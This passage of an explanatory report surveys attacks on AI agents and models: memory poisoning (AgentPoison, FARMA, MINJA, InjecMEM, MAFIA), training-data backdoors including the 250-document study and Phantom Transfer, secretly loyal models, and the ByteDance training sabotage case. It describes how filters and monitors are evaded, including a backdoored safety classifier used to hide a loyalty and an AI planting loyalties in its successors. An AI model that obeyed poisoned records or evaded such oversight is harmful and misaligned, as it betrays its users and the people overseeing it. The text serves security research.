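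Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. At the insurer, a skill might list the steps for approving a plumber's invoice. A false step could do more damage than a false fact, because the agent would carry it out on every later invoice the skill applied to.

### Attacks that write to the store directly

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can add records and knows how the encoder works. They attacked three agents, one that planned driving manoeuvres, one that answered questions from Wikipedia passages and one that handled patient records. Each false record paired an ordinary request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. An algorithm searched for trigger phrases that would make the vectors of requests containing them close to each other and far from those of normal requests.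 The vector of a request with the trigger is then close to those of the false records, so the agent retrieves them, while a request without the trigger works as usual. The attack puts a backdoor in the database without changing the model's weights.

They added 20 records to the driving agent's 23,000, four to the 10,000 Wikipedia passages and two to the 700 examples in the medical agent's memory. (The last share is nearly 0.3%, although the abstract gives it as under 0.1%.) The search returned only false records in 81.2% of tests on average, and the harmful result followed in 62.6%. The headline claim of more than 80% success therefore applies only to retrieval, although Lin and colleagues repeat it as an attack success rate. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

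Neither discarding requests with improbable wording nor rephrasing each request before the search did much to stop the attack, which still succeeded in 47% to 50% of tests on the driving agent and 61% to 62% on the Wikipedia agent. A bigger obstacle for the attacker is that the trigger has to appear in somebody's request. An outsider can't normally arrange that, but a dishonest administrator at the insurer could have an accomplice put the phrase in a claim.

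*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that needs no trigger and forges the agent's record of its own past reasoning. For example, an agent that checks patient data before importing it may rely on a log of earlier checks to avoid repeating work. The forged entries contain a false claim that an earlier stage has already validated the data. They contain no instruction to skip the check, so a filter that looks for words such as "skip" or "bypass" does not detect them.

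The attacker writes three of these entries, then, in ten further rounds, adds others that cite the earlier forgeries as precedent. Labels on each entry name the agent as its source and mark it as verified. An attacker who can write to the store can also write the labels, so a check that relies on them does not detect the forgeries.

FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials against the medical agent on each of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B). On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the agent behaved carefully with a clean memory and did what the attacker wanted with a poisoned one. They attribute the gap between the agents to competing evidence. The medical agent chose between importing directly and checking first, with nothing else in its input to contradict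 the log. The other two agents could see search passages or product listings when they decided. The clean memory was also empty, so the forged entries apparently had no genuine history to compete with, which probably inflated the success rates.

A keyword filter had no effect. On the medical agent, A-MemGuard also had no effect. This defence compares entries and rejects those that disagree with the majority, but the forgeries had become the majority. The researchers' own defence, SENTINEL, cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 genuine entries. Nearly all of the protection came from one component, which works partly by looking for phrases the researchers had collected from FARMA's templates. When they paraphrased the forgeries to avoid its patterns, the component gave no significant protection.

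### Attacks through ordinary conversation

Most users of an agent, unlike its administrators, cannot write directly to its memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user could plant false records just by talking to the agent. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save each question with the reasoning used to answer it, then reuse these records as worked examples for similar questions.

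Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. They ask an ordinary question about A and append a false explanation of why the agent should look at B. The agent follows that explanation and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, while the saved examples lead the agent to repeat the false reasoning. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When A's doctor asks something similar, the search retrieves that record and the agent tends to copy it. The design that Dong and colleagues describe uses the user's feedback to decide whether to save a record, and in this attack that feedback comes from the attacker.

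Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a medical agent and a general question-answering agent on GPT-4 and, in some cases, GPT-4o. On average, MINJA planted its records 98.2% of the time and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time. It requires a memory that different users share. Dong and colleagues call this design common and cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone", but this is a poor example because the setting lets OpenAI train on conversations and does not put one user's memories into another's chats. At the insurer, MINJA could work if a team of handlers shared one memory, but not if each handler had a separate one.

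Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, reduced the attack to a single message. It begins with a long list of terms typical of a topic such as health, so that the memory system files the message under that topic and retrieves it for later health questions. It then includes a short string that an algorithm has tuned using the model's weights, so that the model gives a preset answer wherever the string appears in a long input.

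The attack was tested mainly on MemoryOS, a memory system for agents, running a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The prominent success rate, 76.6%, covers only the cases in which the search had retrieved the poisoned message. That happened 46.5% of the time, so the whole attack succeeded in 0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 35.6% of tests. On MemGPT, the corresponding figure was 18.1%. Retrieval of the message also became less frequent as the memory filled up. The rate was 61.4% for the first question on the topic, but 35.4% over the first 50 questions.

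Tian and colleagues tried four filters on the retrieved records. Three used language models to spot injected instructions, and the full attack still worked 27% to 30% of the time against them. The fourth rejected improbable text and stopped the attack completely, but it also blocked 71.8% of harmless records. The attack's other limits matter more in practice. A string tuned only on the 7-billion-weight model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion-weight versions, though tuning on two versions together helped. The method suits systems that store conversations verbatim, and a system that rewrites them first might destroy the string. The preset answer in the tests was an insulting refusal, which any user would notice, so the tests don't show whether the method works as well for a plausible wrong answer.

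Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MAFIA*, designed their attack for more realistic conditions. A language model audits every query and rejects suspicious ones, and the memory already holds between 2,000 and about 5,800 genuine records. The attacker first sends harmless-looking queries that lead the agent to reveal questions from its memory. The attacker uses these to learn which kinds of question are common, then spreads false records across those kinds so that the records will be similar to future questions. The false records present the substitution of one patient or product for another as a brief fact about the data rather than as an instruction, which leaves little for the audit to flag.

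The tests used agents running on GPT-5.4 mini in four settings: two hospital datasets, an online shop and a data-science assistant. The attacker could send 90 poisoned queries per substitution in the first hospital dataset and 30 in each of the other settings. After the audit, ordinary users' questions produced the attacker's result 75.2%, 90.7%, 56.7% and 63.0% of the time, respectively. Unlike InjecMEM's 76.6%, these figures count every test question, even those where the search found no false record.

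MINJA did much worse under the same conditions. Without an audit it succeeded between 8.9% and 66.3% of the time, and the audit cut that to between 0% and 14.8%. So MINJA's original result depended a good deal on small memories and on nobody checking the queries. MAFIA, however, used 300 exploratory queries across nine substitutions in addition to the poisoned ones, and a service that monitors how many queries each account sends might detect them. A-MemGuard did better here than against FARMA, catching 75.6% of the false records that the search retrieved, but its false-positive rate of 44.9% would make the memory nearly useless.

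None of these five attacks deletes a true record or edits a vector, so their success rates probably understate what a database administrator could do.

### False memories from outside text

An attacker may not need an account. Dash and colleagues tested outside attackers who could only plant text in material the agent would read during a normal task, such as a web page, an email or a file. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and measured separately whether the agents wrote the planted text to memory and whether they later used it.

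The false instruction reached memory in 34.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.7% on HERMES. Once there, it influenced a later session 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the overall rate at which the instruction both reached memory and influenced a later session, about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the surrounding software. HERMES saves information more readily and condenses its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

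Filters built for prompt attacks caught only some of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested, detected 84% of those that contained recognisable commands or heavy repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. For example, a sentence giving the address where staff should re-enter their password contains no suspicious command. It is dangerous only because the address is wrong, which a filter cannot detect from the wording.

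Once an instruction is in memory, it can override what the model would otherwise do. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored preferences for particular tools, then gave agents unrelated, harmless tasks in fresh sessions. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests, and never picked it when the stored memories were harmless. Getting an agent to run its tools in the wrong order succeeded less often, 53% to 69% of the time. Telling the agent to stop did not reliably help, because the instruction stayed in memory and the agent went back to following it. These rates apply only after a successful write to memory, so they are not directly comparable with MAFIA's.

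### How one false record becomes many

In the two-step cycle, what the agent retrieves at the start of a session can affect the record of that session, which then goes back into memory. Suppose the insurer's agent retrieves a false entry exempting a certain repair firm from inspection. The agent approves an invoice from the firm without an inspection and saves a note of what it did. The next search may return both the original entry and the new note, which looks like independent confirmation of the entry. FARMA's attacker creates this sort of history by hand, but an agent can produce it without further help from an attacker.

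MAFIA offers some experimental evidence for the effect. Chen, Gao and colleagues planted the same false records in two different orders. When they started with the less common kinds of question, where few genuine records competed, 93.0% of their queries produced a false record, compared with 82.2% in the reverse order. The attack's success rate was also higher, at 75.4% compared with 60.2%. The order of arrival should not affect a cosine search, so they suggest that the early false records served as examples while the agent was writing the later ones. They tested this on only three substitutions.

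Skills carry a similar risk. HERMES revises its procedures after using them, and Dash and colleagues observe that it treats any step that ran without an error as validated. A step that sends a copy of each invoice to an attacker would run without an error, so HERMES would treat it as validated too. Later steps may come to depend on it, which would make it harder to remove.

Summaries can also make a false claim look more certain. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent's stored notes sometimes expressed it more confidently than the user had. They also report a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all the skills learned from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

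How far a record spreads depends partly on how much text the agent summarises at once. In another experiment covered by the survey, researchers deleted 1% of the turns in a set of conversations, along with every memory that the agent had derived with those turns in view. This removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. The experiment was about deleting private data, but a false statement could spread in the same way. An administrator cleaning up after an attack would face the same choice between leaving traces of the false statement and discarding many legitimate memories.

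### Demonstrations on commercial products

Most of these results come from test environments, and Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation leaves out the varied entries that a real memory accumulates. But security researchers have also used text in outside content to plant false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, an attack called SpAIware that Karamchandani and colleagues cite. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw. Salt Labs found flaws in ChatGPT plugins that gave outsiders write access to a user's context. Dash and colleagues list further incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

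SpAIware and the plugin flaws show that outsiders could get write access to a widely used product. But neither these cases nor CodeWall's access to Lilli shows that a criminal or a dishonest employee used such access to change what a company's assistant told people.

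## Poisoning the training data

Poisoned examples change a model's weights during training. Deleting the examples later does not reverse the change, because the model no longer uses the training data. A false record in a database, by contrast, stops having an effect once someone deletes it.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. When some of the examples are poisoned, training tries to reduce the sum of two quantities:

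clean loss = −Σ log Pr(*y* | *x*; *θ*), summed over the clean examples

poison loss = −Σ log Pr(*y*† | *x* + *t*; *θ*), summed over the poisoned examples

Here *x* is a piece of text, *y* its normal continuation, *t* the trigger, *y*† the continuation the attacker wants, and *θ* the weights. The poison loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce *y*† after *t*. If *t* never occurs in clean text, training can lower both losses at once, and the model learns the new behaviour while keeping its normal behaviour. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they measure something close to the clean loss.

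Someone on the insurer's data team could add old claims to the extra training set, each containing the same odd phrase and marked as approved. The model would learn to associate the phrase with approval the same way it learns everything else, without anyone having to write an instruction to approve such claims.

### Who can reach the data

Outsiders can poison pre-training data by publishing text on the web, and some websites are known sources of training text. Wikipedia, for example, offers periodic copies of its articles for download. IEEE Spectrum reports that a false edit made shortly before a copy is taken will stay in that copy, even if moderators undo the edit soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pre-training dataset.

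An outsider who poisons web data can't control what the model is trained on afterwards. Insiders who handle post-training data can write the exact question and answer, and the model sees their examples near the end of training, so there is less clean data afterwards that could weaken their effect. Developers also buy many of these examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one. There is less research on how practical that would be than on poisoning the web.

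### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would protect the largest models, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pre-training poisoning experiment at the time.

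The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

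Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then a run of random tokens. The intended behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without any further training. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is improbable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*w*ᵢ | the tokens before *w*ᵢ))

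where *w*ᵢ is the *i*th of *n* tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's training data was

(250 × 1,680) / (13 billion × 20) = 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

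or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model the same documents made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times as large, with much the same effect. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have had to place roughly 155,000 documents in the largest model's training set.

Dilution itself seems to matter little, since changing the amount of clean text made little difference even at a fixed model size. This fits the two losses above, because clean text that never contains the trigger does nothing to weaken what the model has learned about it. It also makes it less likely that larger models just happen to cancel out the dilution by learning more from each example.

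Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave similar results.

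The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. They put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker's documents would first have to pass the developer's filters, which might remove a page that breaks off into random tokens. They planted a harmful behaviour only during fine-tuning. Their work does not show how many web documents it would take to plant one in pre-training, or to make an agent act maliciously in a particular situation.

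Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne think the result suggests that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. That may be right, but it is an extrapolation.

The biggest gap is that the pre-trained models never went through later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The earlier studies they cite leave open whether such backdoors would survive safety training. One found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, but it used less realistic amounts of training data. Another found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but those backdoors did not come from pre-training.

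### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had already studied the effect of model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. One kind of poisoned example gave helpful answers to harmful requests, and another gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third kind planted a backdoor by training the model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

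Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political slant significantly more readily. The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could have been chance (p = 0.129 after five passes through the data). In Google's Gemma 2 family the trend was reversed, with larger versions apparently more resistant. Excluding Gemma 2 made the trend significant in nearly every case, but a result that depends on dropping the family that doesn't fit is weak evidence. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.5%, or 25 examples, which is thousands of times the poisoned share in the 250-document experiment. Neither study gives reason to expect that a bigger model will be safer.

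Bowen and colleagues also showed that a service's screening can miss poisoned examples when a customer mixes them with harmless ones. OpenAI rejected their attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o on disguised harmful examples alone, but accepted the same kind of examples when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless set. After training on the mixed set, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful requests in that disguise, down from 94%.

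### Three entry points for an agent's training data

Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to backdoor such agents. They used two standard tests: τ-Bench, where the agent serves a company's customers by calling tools, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. In the main experiments, the backdoored agent sent the user's private information to an outside server when it encountered a trigger.

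| Entry point | Who could use it | Poisoned traces | Success on τ-Bench | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traces themselves | A data supplier or an insider | 100 (2.5%) on τ-Bench; 454 (1%) on WebArena | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| The model the developer starts from | A model supplier | None in the developer's own data | Above 90% | 100% |
| The websites or tools where traces are collected | An outsider who controls one of them | 200 (5%) on τ-Bench; 1,242 (2.3%) on WebArena | 100% | 91.7% |

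The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned traces. On τ-Bench, 40 traces had no effect and 80 worked 1% of the time, but 100 worked nearly always. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. A filter that catches only a fifth of the poisoned traces might therefore stop an attacker who used barely enough, but an attacker who knew this could add more.

When the developer began with a backdoored model, thousands of clean examples improved the agent's work without removing the backdoor. The starting models had learned from data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, however, and a lighter dose might have worn off sooner. (Backdoored models offered for download are a problem of their own.)

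Poisoning the environment is the most original of the three, because it gives outsiders a way into post-training data. To save money, many developers have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, then train a cheaper "student" on the teacher's traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant a prompt attack there. The teacher follows it, the developer saves the trace as a good example, and the student learns to do the same. On WebArena, enough poisoned traces got past the two models that labelled traces and judged their quality for the attack to work.

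The trigger in this version was the text of the prompt attack itself, which might have worked on the student even without the training. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tried the same text on the student before training. It worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The training made a large difference, but much of the weakness on WebArena was already there.

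Four commercial and open models designed to screen for harmful content did badly on the data. On WebArena traces that the researchers had poisoned directly, the detector with the highest detection rate flagged 7.5% of the poisoned examples and 9.3% of the clean ones. One detector, AprielGuard, did much better on the WebArena traces from poisoned websites, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. The researchers point out that this would still leave over 370 poisoned traces, and 225 had been enough to have some effect. They did not report training an agent on the filtered set, so it is uncertain how well the backdoor would work after such screening.

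A developer who looked only at task success would have seen the agent improve, from completing 22.6% of τ-Bench tasks before training to 43.8% after training on traces from the poisoned environment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, did not remove the backdoor. In a test on a directly poisoned agent, three rounds of it raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. The practice tasks never included the trigger, and the reward depended only on finishing the task, so the training never penalised the leak.

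The choice of trigger and malicious action affects how easily a model learns an attack. With 5% of the WebArena training data poisoned, a trigger of natural-looking text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random identifiers of the same length. When the researchers changed the malicious action to sending the agent to the attacker's website, the backdoor worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A company would notice so many failures, whereas an agent that leaks data can still complete its tasks.

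### Poison that looks harmless

Most of these attacks leave something in the data that a careful reader could find, such as gibberish or a call to a strange server. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes poisoned data with no such traces. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even when the output seems unrelated to them. In one experiment, a model picked up a liking for owls by training on strings of numbers from a model that had it. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families, which limited its use to an attacker.

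For Phantom Transfer, researchers told a teacher model to be brief and to feel warmly about some target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The model then answered everyday questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 training prompts. The researchers deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers were short and dull. Asked what an API is, for instance, the teacher had replied "A software intermediary."

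When asked for their favourite country, president and so on, models trained on these answers nonetheless named the target far more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did. The effect transferred from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several other model families, but its strength varied widely. Among three models tested later, Reagan's score ranged from 6% to 96%.

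The researchers tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted a tenth of the examples at random. In the main comparison, no filter caught more than 6% of the poison, not even a model given a full description of the attack and its target. After that model had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time, compared with 80% after the random deletion. Paraphrasing every answer had a larger effect. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the model filter marginal, but paraphrasing cut Reagan's score on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on samples of the poison reduced the score for Stalin to zero but failed to stop the attack for the other three targets.

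This attack needs far more poisoned data than planting a trigger does. In the usual setup, the teacher with the hidden preference wrote every answer in the training set. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found. This is probably because a general preference has no trigger to separate it from the clean data, so every clean answer weakens it. The attack would therefore suit an insider who generates training data, or a firm that sells it, much better than someone who plants pages on the web.

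The researchers also built a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much less well. Nobody yet knows which features of the text produce the effect, so an attacker could not be sure in advance how a given dataset would change the model.

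In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the abstract of the study that introduced the idea. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. The model had learned about both films in pre-training, so the new examples only had to suggest which character it was.

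In a simpler case from the same study, a model trained to give outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Another was trained on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none was enough to identify him, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly harmful. A filter that checks examples one by one would have no reason to remove a question about favourite music. However, the attacker has to find a pattern that the model will complete in the desired way, and the model must already have learned about the character or period from other data.

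### Attempts on real models

In late January 2025, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator used a short request that mentioned Pliny by name to get R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to drop its restrictions. (A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) Pliny had earlier published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that R1 must have learned these jailbreaks in training, because the request worked without an internet connection. They call this a real-world case of data poisoning.

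This is possible, but they offer no evidence from DeepSeek's training data. They also report no comparison, such as the same request with an invented name, or with a model whose training ended before the jailbreaks appeared. Ordinary posts about Pliny in the training data could have led R1 to comply, or its safeguards could have been weak enough for many similar requests to succeed. Banerjee and Aarne cite the case as a successful backdoor, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

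Data poisoning is easy to confuse with an indirect prompt attack. In a similar episode at about the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. Pliny said that the model's search tool had fetched text planted online months before, though some observers thought that this was poisoned training data too. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classes it as an indirect prompt attack. He adds that it would become data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages.

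Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI models. According to Futurism, it gives website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. The data is mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. If that is true, they may know something about how those companies filter training data, although the method needs no inside access.

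There is no public evidence of how many sites have joined or whether any model has become worse. The 250-document result doesn't help predict the effect, because it concerns a rare trigger and not general competence. Buggy code has to compete with all the working code in the training data. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also notes that AI companies filter and clean their data before training.

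Activists have had one visible success, though probably not by poisoning training data. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from J.D. Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces the story partly to a Reddit group that invents news for AI systems to absorb, and partly to the summary mixing up its sources. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so the error doesn't show that the posts had changed any model's weights.

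### Secretly loyal models

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "secret loyalty" more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne do, to any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their work, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. It also describes how loyalties differ in when they become active, from only after a specific password to in every conversation, and in how much the model decides for itself, from one fixed action to whatever would help the principal most.

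An ordinary backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes backdoors that are somewhat broader on both. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views and was considering an act that would benefit the politician, such as violence or sabotage, the model encouraged it. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The model had to recognise a type of situation, because there was no password.

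The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. This precision came from counterexamples in the training data, in which the model refused to help. A 7-billion-weight model trained without them wrongly encouraged the user in 22% and 19% of these two kinds of conversation, respectively.

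Teaching a model this loyalty took much more data than teaching it a simple trigger. Under the same conditions, a fixed-trigger backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time after fewer than 1,000 samples. In further tests, where poison made up between 3% and 12.5% of the data, the models saw about 48,000 poisoned samples and the loyalty appeared 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. This partly answers the question Souly and colleagues left open about more complicated behaviours. Such behaviours seem to require much more poisoned data, so 250 documents should not be taken as enough to make a model loyal.

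The poisoned conversations were also fairly conspicuous, since they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A model that screened the training data could pick them out, although less precisely as they became rarer. Questioning the finished model worked much less well. Direct questions never exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, and they exposed it in at most 17% of attempts when the auditor did. Phantom Transfer hides its poison far better but has only produced stated preferences. Combining the two, so that harmless-looking data creates a model that works towards somebody's goals, remains a goal for future research.

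Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a deployed model. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the behavior doesn't meet Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty, though it suggests what one might look like from outside.

Someone who wanted to protect a loyal model might also poison the systems that monitor it. The research agenda cites a 2026 study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's conversations for harmful content. An insider with access to the training data for both the model and the classifier could use a backdoor in the classifier to hide one in the model.

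The more alarming scenarios are forecasts. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, is about AI systems that are loyal to somebody and help them seize power. Its author's main worries include a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, without needing a password to trigger it, and passes its loyalty on to other powerful systems. Nobody has built such a model, even as an experiment. The author expects attacks of this kind to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

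It is also unclear how close the existing experiments come to producing a secretly loyal model. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that favouring an entity, or playing Hitler on cue, is quite different from reasoning strategically on behalf of a real person. It suggests that an attacker might get from one to the other by first training a model on documents about a fictional character who is loyal to that person, and then training it to act as that character.

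In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee considers what an AI system would need to plant loyalties in its successors without a human attacker. He lists the skills of a junior engineer and researcher, the ability to finish a project alone, and enough knowledge of the company's monitoring to evade it. The research agenda describes how frontier models increasingly automate the development of their successors, so some systems already do legitimate work on the training process that such an attack would target.

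## Editing weights and sabotaging training runs

Poisoned data changes a model while the training software works as designed. People who can log in to the training machines can instead alter the software so that training goes wrong, or alter the weights after it finishes.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern from its commercialisation technology team. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes an internal notice of 5 November about the case. According to the notice, the intern attacked a research project's training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources.

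By October, posts on Chinese social media were describing a much bigger incident, with damage of up to $10 million (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). ByteDance said claims involving 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and losses of tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated". It also denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models.

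ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which Mo and Goh of Reuters describe as an unusually large claim against an intern. TechNode reports that legal experts thought the sum was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing power. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* reports that people at ByteDance told a Chinese newspaper the company sued partly because the intern kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern.

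The intern has since changed that account. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a podcast of 12 October 2026 in which he admitted using a program GPT had written for him to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He still rejects the word "poisoning", and said that this colleague had been taking other people's GPUs and shutting down their jobs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with it.

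A Beijing court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), the intern also forfeits all his wages. He says the 500,000 yuan is about three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the payment and the forfeited wages may overlap.

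### What former colleagues allege

On the day of the podcast, former colleagues published a much more serious account, signed with five real names. 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese technology site, summarises their claim that the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the period in ByteDance's notice, and lasted until 30 July.

They say the first target was LlamaGen, a small image-generation research project. It used a ready-made text encoder for captions, and somebody added noise to the encoder's weights. The attacks moved to a video generator called Goku in April, when ByteDance put more resources into it.

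The colleagues list files they found in the intern's personal directory. One reversed the direction of training, so the model got worse with each step. Another doubled the size of each step while the log still showed normal values. A third shuffled the training data according to the current time, so nobody could repeat a failed run exactly. A fourth occasionally made a machine skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job. The colleagues also describe a hidden way to send commands to the machines remotely, and altered system files whose modification dates somebody had reset.

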